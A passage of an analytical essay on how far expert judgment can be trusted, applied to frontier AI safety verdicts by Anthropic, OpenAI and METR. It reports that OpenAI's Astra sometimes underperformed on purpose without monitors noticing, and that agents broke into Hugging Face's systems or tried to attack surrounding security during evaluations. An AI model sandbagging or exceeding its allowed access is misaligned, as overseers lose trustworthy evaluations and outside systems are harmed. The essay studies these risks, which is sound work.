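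Predicting whether a share will rise doesn't meet the first condition. If public information could predict the price, other traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. Traders get plenty of practice, and quicker and clearer feedback than people in most professions, but they can't learn a pattern that doesn't exist. Kahneman compared the results of 25 wealth advisers over eight years and found that none was consistently better than the others, though the advisers and their managers believed they were exercising skill.

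People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

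An earlier review by James Shanteau broadly supports the two conditions. He found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance among clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges and stockbrokers. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and poor at others. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is usual.

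Fractionated expertise makes confidence harder to interpret, because an expert who has earned confidence in one task may feel just as confident in another. Kahneman and Klein write that people have no inner marker to distinguish a skilled intuition from a guess. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to this problem. Structural engineers, for example, tend to say when a question is outside their expertise, perhaps because their mistakes have direct and visible consequences.

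Most of the professions in which rules have beaten experts are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Kahneman and Klein argue that the studies don't show that experts are inept, because no one has found clinicians missing a strong, simple cue that a formula used. The cues were mostly weak, and a formula can detect weak cues in a large set of records and apply them consistently, which people find hard. Kahneman and Klein think rules also win when a task is so predictable that people do worse only when their attention lapses.

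The first condition is difficult to check without data. If experts predict badly, the outcome may be unpredictable, or the experts may have had no chance to learn. Comparing the experts with a formula can sometimes distinguish these explanations. In the Pennsylvania parole study, three recorded facts predicted failure modestly and the interviewers' ratings hardly at all, so the interviewers had at least a weak pattern to find. Without recorded outcomes, nobody can build a formula for this comparison.

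### Political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent many years collecting experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events, and published the results in 2005. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts were highly educated and experienced but forecast no better than untrained people who read newspapers.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that forecasting long-term historical developments is "simply impossible", because history depends on too many accidents. For example, they argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

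Tetlock's finding that experts and newspaper readers scored about the same doesn't quite establish that the events were unpredictable. The scores would also be similar if the events were partly predictable and neither group had ever had useful feedback on forecasts of this kind. A forecast about the next ten years takes ten years to check, and by then the expert can usually find a reason why it was nearly right.

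Short-range forecasts give people more opportunity to learn. Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events for a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Most questions had an answer within a year, and the organisers scored every forecast. Some volunteers stayed ahead of the rest from one year to the next, which luck alone would not produce, and brief training in probability improved accuracy. Tetlock's earlier finding is therefore a reason to distrust confident long-range predictions, but not all political forecasts.

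### Training, scoring and pooling

If feedback makes weather forecasters well calibrated, training with feedback might do the same for others. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested how far the benefits of such training carry over to other tasks. The training helped modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. A shorter course of three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before training. The results are encouraging for forecasters whose training resembles their real work, but an expert who has learned to be calibrated about trivia may still be overconfident about patients.

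Another approach is to score experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known version, which Roger Cooke developed. Each expert assigns probabilities to a range of possible values, and the method compares these with the observed values. Experts whose probabilities match the observations get more weight, and those who do badly enough get none. The method relies on experts who do well on the test questions also doing well on the question that matters, which fractionated expertise makes uncertain.

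McAndrew and colleagues report that more elaborate ways of combining forecasts have improved only marginally on a simple average, which weights all forecasts equally. Similarly, fitted weights for cues often improve little on equal weights. McAndrew and colleagues also cite research in which experts forecast better than novices, though large crowds of novices can rival the experts.

An average of good probabilities tends to be too cautious. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and two doctors each find a different, independent sign that on its own raises the probability to 80%. Their average is 80%, but someone who knew both signs would put it at about 94%, because each sign multiplies the odds by four, raising them from even to 16 to 1. Statisticians have therefore developed ways to adjust the forecast after averaging, but they need past outcomes to know how large the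 adjustment should be.

Averaging also can't remove an error that all the experts share. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that this matters when feedback is missing. A forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another, and who updates them correctly, can always expect to be well calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, they can expect it for a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

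Suppose an engineer designs ten bridges using the same formula for the strength of steel and gives each a 90% chance of lasting 50 years. The engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the formula is right, in which case every bridge will last, and a 10% chance that it is wrong, in which case they will all fail. The 90% forecast is reasonable for each bridge, even though the share that lasts will be either 100% or zero. The engineer can revise the forecast if the bridges go up one after another and the first one fails, but not if all ten go up at once. In that case, asking ten more engineers who trust the same formula won't help.

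## How expert judgment is used to assess frontier AI, and how it has scored

Before a company releases a frontier AI system, one of the most capable of its time, someone has to decide whether it could do serious harm. The company runs many tests, but people decide what the results mean, and they have rarely learned whether earlier such decisions were right. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, publish enough about their assessments to show where they rely on this judgment.

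### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic publishes a system card with each of its Claude models, describing what the model can do and how the company tested it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and requires stronger safeguards for models that cross them. One threshold concerns AI that automates AI research, because models that greatly speed up work on their successors could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

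A model that fails at research tasks can't replace a researcher, so tests were enough to rule this out while models still failed them. By February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its models were passing most of those tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument Anthropic used instead and found that it rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and therefore that the risk of the model automating any kind of research was very low.

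METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before it could take over anyone's whole job.

The employees were a reasonable choice of judges. They presumably use the model every day and soon find out whether its code works, so on that question they come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition. But they get no such feedback on whether the model could replace a colleague, and they work for the company that wants to release it.

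Anthropic could have checked the verdict by giving Opus 4.6 a junior researcher's assignments for several months and comparing the results. But new models were arriving every few weeks or months, so the answer would have come too late to affect the release.

### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic's later verdicts on research automation are easier to check because they concerned a number. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reported that the model was still far from substituting for the company's scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI.

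Anthropic had taken a similar position in its public risk report in August, acknowledging a large speed-up from AI but putting it below a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

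An estimate of 1.97 can fairly be described as either "less than two" or "about two", but a policy that attaches consequences to the number two gives a company a reason to prefer "less than two". Readers of the public report could not see how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

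METR spent 11 weeks on a wider study of Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and published it on 5 November. The main measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though the true factor could be 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

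That last figure matters because Anthropic's September verdict was about acceleration caused by AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's central estimates are therefore compatible with Anthropic's verdict, but the uncertainty is wide enough to allow the opposite verdict too.

Staff gave a very different answer in informal Slack polls, where those using the newest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains can differ from the company's. For example, if a project is half coding and half waiting for experiments to run, coding 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

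Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The model's system card, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, gives an estimated factor of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). Anthropic refitted its trend 100 times to allow for uncertainty in the data, and 32 of the refits gave a factor of two or more. Anthropic still judged that the model did not cross the threshold.

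A day later, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its planned share offering and disclosed that it had met the threshold after all. The best estimate had not changed, but the first verdict concerned the released model, while the second was based on the progress the company expected from future models. The policy's wording allowed both verdicts because it applies when the company "observes or expects" a given acceleration.

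METR's study is much better evidence than a staff survey, but outsiders can't check it. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on one expert panel's reading of unpublished evidence.

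### Low, very low and "with some uncertainty"

Several of Anthropic's other judgments are not numerical. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated alignment risk, roughly the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, as "very low". In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low" because it was less certain after disclosing incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

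A careful assessor should revise a verdict after bad news. But it is hard to say whether "very low" had been a mistake, because it gives no numerical probability from which to calculate a Brier score. The incidents may have exposed a serious error if it meant one chance in 10,000, but perhaps none if it meant one in 100.

On biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not. Part of the evidence for the later Mythos 5.2 came from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult projects, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants on that project, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model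 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

In this exercise, experts first estimate what they could have done alone and then grade the work. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the threshold was not crossed, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. The question is fair because, without an answer, readers could take the jump from 8.4 to 15 days as a warning or the 3 out of 10 as reassurance.

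### OpenAI's Critical verdict on GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on "expert assessments" and a few days of internal evaluations. By 18 August, it said it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it declared that Astra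 did (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

The first verdict needed much less evidence than the last. To say that a capability can't be ruled out, an assessor only has to be unconvinced that the model lacks it. OpenAI paused some internal work with Astra on that basis, without waiting for certainty.

By September OpenAI had more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web scripts in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary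 user's account.

This verdict depends less on opinion than Anthropic's verdicts do, because a test can show whether an attack works. OpenAI's experts ran the test, and the software's makers can check whether the newly reported flaws are real. It still takes judgment to count one browser and one operating system as "many" critical systems. It is harder to show that a model can't do something, because the assessors may have failed to draw the ability out.

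Models may also hide their abilities. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out, that the model could sometimes underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing. Astra did this in tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found it better than its predecessor at respecting safety restrictions overall. But the result weakens any future verdict based on a model's poor performance.

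OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test drew on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

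These are outcomes in a limited sense, and they favour Astra. Whether they justify the word "sufficiently" is still a judgment about how real attackers will behave and how much harm is tolerable. A severe attack carried out with Astra would be strong evidence against that judgment, but a year without one would be only weak evidence for it, because severe attacks might have been rare anyway.

### Risk models built from expert estimates

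Some researchers have responded to vague verdicts by breaking a risk into parts and asking experts to put a number on each. Murray and colleagues did this in a 2025 pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They gave experts results from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and asked how likely harm-related events would be if an AI model could solve tasks of a certain difficulty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a larger project from the same year, built nine models of cyberattacks. Each combines estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

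Suppose ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If experts think a new AI model would attract five more groups and double the success rate, the expected damage rises to $30 million. Anyone who disagrees can see which estimate to dispute, which they couldn't do if the experts had only rated the risk "low".

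The drawback is that errors multiply. If the experts overestimate all four inputs by a factor of two, the answer is 16 times too high. Independent errors would partly cancel, but experts who overrate a model's skill will probably overestimate several inputs at once. A final figure in dollars can also make it easy to forget that the numbers connecting the measured benchmark scores to damage are opinions.

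A safety case has a similar problem. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a fragment of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and asked how sure an assessor must be of each of its seven parts, all of which must hold. One is that the developer would take the model offline within a day of learning that it was no longer safe. To assess that part, someone has to forecast whether executives would follow an emergency protocol that costs them a great deal of money.

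If the seven parts are independent, the chance that all of them hold is the product of their probabilities. For the whole to reach 95%, each part must be about 99.3% certain, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts without assuming independence. This gives nearly the same answer, because seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. Assessors who were 95% sure of each part would be only about 70% sure of the whole, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts.

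Barrett and colleagues note that an argument could do better if several separate lines of evidence supported the same claim, but they doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% on claims about the future. Practitioners seem to agree. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases had a negative view of such calculations, and one had a positive view. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, advise using the totals only to compare arguments, because the absolute values mean little.

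### A Delphi panel of language models

A common way to get the probabilities is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of what the others said, and revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity keeps a senior person from dominating. But human panels are slow, and a second panel may give a different answer.

Barrett and colleagues replaced the people with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. They gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and set the model to produce varied answers. After each round, they gave the copies the individual estimates and the overall statistics. They stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

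The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions appeared after the model's training data ended, and all had known answers. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the Metaculus forecasters, even though the forecasters had more recent information, sometimes by more than six months.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the people did, and good calibration doesn't show that it could tell likely events from unlikely ones. A hundred questions is also a small sample for comparing calibration, because only a few fall in each probability band.

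The researchers then asked the panel about eight doubts concerning a published safety case, repeating the procedure ten times for each.

| Doubt | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Threat actors' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5 |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% ± 6 |
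| Evaluators bias tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4 |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% ± 7 |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 |

The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations across the ten runs. They are small, so anyone can rerun the procedure and get roughly the same answer. Barrett and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it is an advantage over a human panel. An outsider can also change the wording of a question or the list of roles and see how much the answer changes, which would be tedious with people and impossible with a verdict reached in a meeting.

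The panel's results can be reproducible and still be wrong. All 50 panelists are the same model with different job titles, so they share its errors, and running the panel again repeats them. The weighting doesn't help, because it gives more influence to a copy that keeps a wrong answer than to one that changes its answer.

Seven of the eight estimates also lie between 62% and 73%, even though the doubts have little in common. The panel may be giving a similar number to any plausible-sounding worry. The Metaculus test can't settle this, because its questions had deadlines and definite answers. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has neither, so it is unclear what an estimate of 71% means or how anyone could show that the right figure was 40%.

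### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Some experts have made predictions about AI that researchers could later score. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests). It later surveyed specialists in biology and biosecurity about AI and epidemics. METR collected forecasts before a 2025 trial of how AI tools affected programmers' speed.

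| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad? | AI experts | 2030 | 2025 |
| | Superforecasters | 2035 | 2025 |
| When will AI match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test? | Most biology and biosecurity experts | After 2030 | 2025 |
| How will AI tools change the time programmers take? | The programmers | 24% less | 19% more |
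| | Economists | 39% less | 19% more |
| | Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 19% more |

The tournament also covered three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and progress on all three was faster than most participants expected. Counting the mathematics forecast above, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on the four questions, and AI experts gave 24.6%. The experts did better, but both groups underestimated progress. The four questions are not independent, because one surge in the abilities of language models could make all the forecasts wrong.

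In METR's trial, experts erred in the other direction, overestimating how much AI helped them. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and the trial randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. With AI they took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. They got the direction of the effect wrong even though they were judging their own work in their own field. This is a good reason to discount Anthropic's Slack polls, but not to assume that its staff have gained nothing, because the models have improved greatly since early 2025.

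METR tried to repeat the trial later in 2025. Ten of the original programmers took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were presumably the tasks where AI helped most, so the follow-up probably underestimates the speed-up. This is another case of selective labels, and METR warned that it made the new results unreliable.

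A more recent forecast also seems to have been too cautious. The commentator thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about 2 times. But this compares the forecast with an uncertain estimate, whose lower end touches the top of Greenblatt's range.

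Forecasters underestimated how soon AI models would pass difficult tests and overestimated how much those models would help with real work, so shifting every forecast in the same direction would not correct expert judgment about AI. Safety verdicts also require experts to judge, from what a model can do, how often someone will use it to cause a disaster. None of these results measures how well experts make that judgment.

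The biosecurity survey illustrates the problem because it included forecasts of both AI performance and epidemic risk. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The forecast about the test was wrong by at least five years, but it will be a long time before anyone knows how accurate the epidemic forecast was. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by ten to one.

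The Forecasting Research Institute examined whether experts' records on questions that can be scored could help identify whom to trust on those that cannot. Participants in its tournament disagreed widely about whether AI could cause human extinction, but the most worried and least worried had predicted the near future about equally well.

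## What follows when there are no outcomes to build a rule from

Someone who has to decide this month whether to release an AI model can't wait 190 years to learn whether an expert's estimate of epidemic risk was right. What the comparisons of experts with rules imply for that decision depends on four premises:

1. Where researchers had outcomes to check, experts' overall verdicts rarely beat a fixed rule that used the same facts.
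2. An expert's confidence is a good guide to accuracy only if the work offers regular cues and the expert has had quick, clear feedback on them.
3. People who assess a new AI system get almost no feedback on the harms that matter most, such as an attack that kills thousands.
4. For the same reason, nobody can fit a statistical rule to those harms.

The evidence for premise 1 comes from tasks with recorded outcomes, so it doesn't show that experts do equally badly where outcomes are missing. But experts also have less to learn from without outcomes, so there is no obvious reason they should judge better.

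Premise 3 applies only to some harms, because an assessor who thinks a model can write a working browser attack may find out within hours whether it can.

Under Premise 4, weights cannot be fitted, but an equal-weight rule is still possible because it needs no outcome data. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe many AI risks as unprecedented by definition and conclude that early estimates must rely heavily on experts.

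Premises 2 and 3 imply that an assessor's confidence about a rare disaster is little evidence that the verdict is right. They don't imply that the verdict is wrong, and they leave open what a developer should use instead.

### Do experts win by default?

When no statistical rule exists, expert judgment may seem the better choice by default. McAndrew and colleagues give the best reason for this view. They write that when data are scarce, people can draw on similar experiences and unstructured information, whereas a statistical model needs direct examples.

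Suppose an assessor has to judge whether a model would help criminals shut down a water company's pumps. If no AI system has ever been involved in such an attack, the assessor has no past rate to look up, but may know where most earlier break-ins at industrial sites failed. If the intruders usually got stuck on unfamiliar control equipment, and the model gives accurate help with that equipment, the assessor has a specific reason to worry.

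People can use evidence that a fitted rule can't, though they may not use it accurately. McAndrew and colleagues describe this ability as an advantage of human forecasters, but they don't present it as a test result.

The most relevant tests come from risk analysts, who have long consulted experts on questions that existing data can't settle, such as how fast ice sheets will melt. In studies that use Roger Cooke's method, the experts also answer questions from their field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collects 49 such studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety.

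For each test question, an expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. With ten questions, about one true value should fall outside the expert's range. If four do, the expert is probably poorly calibrated, because a well-calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1% of the time. The actual test also checks how often the true value falls above or below the expert's middle estimate.

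Only 133 of the 516 experts passed the calibration test at the usual 5% level. If all of them had been well calibrated, about 490 would have passed. Most of the studies had at least one or two experts who passed, so some people do judge such quantities well, but the analysts needed a test to find them.

The hacking exercise by Murray and colleagues shows how much experts can disagree about AI when they reason from the same evidence. The researchers described a criminal group trying to get malware working inside a large company, and told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. The experts then estimated the criminals' chances with a model that could solve a particular puzzle from the Cybench test but nothing harder. The experts worked in two groups, discussed their first estimates and revised them.

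For the second-hardest of the five puzzles, one group's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%. In the other group, both listed estimates were 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The second group thought isolated puzzles were a poor guide to real malware work, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

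Both arguments are sensible, and nothing in the exercise could show which was right. One member of the first group moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion, so agreement within a panel may partly reflect which argument came up. The groups were tiny and had only 15 minutes for each puzzle, and more time might have brought them closer together. But a developer that had consulted only one of these groups would have seen fairly close agreement and might have mistaken it for accuracy.

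Drawing on a workshop of 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on. The shortage of data may justify asking experts, because nobody else can answer, but it is also a reason to expect their answers to be less accurate.

### Is expert judgment worthless?

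Rules usually match or beat experts, but that doesn't mean a developer can ignore its assessors. Experts who do worse than a rule may still have something to contribute, and in nearly half of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, experts did about as well as the rule. Recht gives a similar count for 48 comparisons in the review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, of which 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinicians. Many of those rules had weights fitted to past outcomes, an advantage that no rule for rare AI disasters has.

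Experts also usually beat chance. The Minnesota counsellors did when predicting students' grades, and clinicians did when predicting violence, but the Pennsylvania parole interviewers barely did.

Many of the successful rules depended on experts for their cues, including the clinical impressions on Wittman's scale and the speculations that Dana and Thomas used in their models. If those cues had been worthless, no way of combining them would have helped.

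It is unclear how much of this applies to AI, because many of these studies tested only how well experts ranked people. An assessor might correctly judge that one model is more dangerous than another and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about how dangerous each one is.

An expert can be useful without being a good forecaster. If a tester says that a model can escape from its test environment through a particular flaw, an engineer can try it. A successful escape is evidence regardless of the tester's record. A judgment that the overall risk is "low" can't be tested this way.

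### Rating the parts before the whole

This is one reason to ask experts for smaller judgments that other people can examine. Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol, a way to do this for business decisions, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review).

The idea goes back to an interview that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in 1956, after he found that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted little. The new interviewers scored six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than intuitive ratings from unstructured interviews had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

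The protocol applies the same sequence to decisions such as buying another company. The buyer first lists a few factors that matter, such as cost savings, hidden liabilities and the quality of the management. People rate each factor using only the evidence about it and without influencing one another. The board waits until all the ratings are in before discussing whether to buy, unless someone finds a fact that settles the matter, such as accounting fraud.

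Rating each factor separately limits the damage from a strong first impression. An investor who has just seen an excellent product demonstration may rate the company's managers too highly. An assessor who has watched a model carry out a spectacular hack may expect its safeguards to be weak, although the model's capability and the strength of its safeguards are different questions.

Kahneman and his co-authors advise against fixed weights and leave the final decision to informed intuition. They argue that executives reject fixed weights because such weights leave no room for intuition, including intuition about how criteria might interact. A rule set in advance therefore restricts judgment more than their protocol does.

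Some evidence supports going further. Dana and Thomas found that people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgments. Tests of structured professional judgment have also mostly scored the total of the item ratings, so they give little support to the expert's final adjustment. In the army study, however, the late intuitive rating improved the prediction. But an army can check later how its recruits performed and decide how much weight to give intuition, which an assessor of rare AI harms can't do.

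A developer could keep both methods by letting the rule set the default decision and asking each assessor to record a separate overall verdict. Anyone departing from the default would have to give a written reason. This would preserve both the rule's result and the assessor's verdict, though it wouldn't settle which method is better.

The protocol itself has had little testing. A venture capital firm that adopted it reported saving time and making some distinctly better decisions, but according to the article, the quantitative effects "will take years to assess". The firm's investors rate a company's founder by comparison with named people they have already met, instead of calling the founder "strong". This kind of scale may still be useful for assessing AI models, since assessors could rate a new model against earlier ones whose behaviour they know.

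### Cooke's method

Separate ratings don't show whose ratings deserve the most trust. Studies of AI risk often select people by their credentials. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. To qualify, each needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. That is a sensible way to exclude people who don't know the subject, but clinicians' experience is only weakly related to their accuracy, and seniority did not identify the better bail judges.

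Cooke's method instead uses the test questions, usually about ten, to give each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how well the expert's ranges fit the true values, and informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. Without the informativeness score, an expert could do well by giving very wide ranges, such as one minute to ten years for how long testers will take to get past a model's safeguards.

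An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight. In practice the accuracy score affects the weight most, because it can differ by a factor of thousands between experts on the same panel.

To check whether the weights help, Cooke and colleagues set them using about 80% of the test questions and scored the panels on the rest. The weighted panel had a higher combined score than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies because it gave narrower ranges. Its average accuracy score was slightly lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for the equally weighted panel. For a safety decision, a wider range that contains the truth may be more valuable.

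Another result doesn't depend on how the method scores ranges. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) cites an analysis of earlier studies in which the weighted panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth in 74% of predictions on questions not used to set the weights.

Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the experts' scores differed only by luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers among the panel's members 1,000 times. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which shows that some experts were better than others across different questions.

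Any particular set of weights may still be unreliable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions, and the analysts repeatedly set weights using 13 of the questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one trial. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to the entire panel's, depending on which questions the analysts used. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of check supports the method in general, not a specific combination of experts. Because they developed or promoted the method, independent tests would be welcome.

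For AI, the harder problem is choosing the test questions. They might be about how many outside testers will get past a model's safeguards in a week, or how the next model will score on a hacking test. Someone who answers these well may still be poor at judging rare disasters. Colson and Cooke point out that even in established fields, analysts rarely observe the quantities they most want to know. Poor performance on the test questions is therefore a good reason to give an assessor less weight, but doing well on them is only a weak reason to trust the assessor about a catastrophe.

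### A scoring sheet for a new model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether releasing a model would give too much help to criminals who attack computer systems. It asks three assessors to rate five items from 0 (no concern) to 4 (severe concern). Each number has a written description. For example, one item is help to novices, where 0 means beginners get no further with the model than with a search engine, and 4 means they can complete a whole attack on a practice network.

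The assessors first rate each item alone. They then discuss their reasons and rate it again, but they don't have to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a similar order for experts' numerical estimates. The second ratings are:

| Item | Assessor A | Assessor B | Assessor C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds unknown software flaws | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
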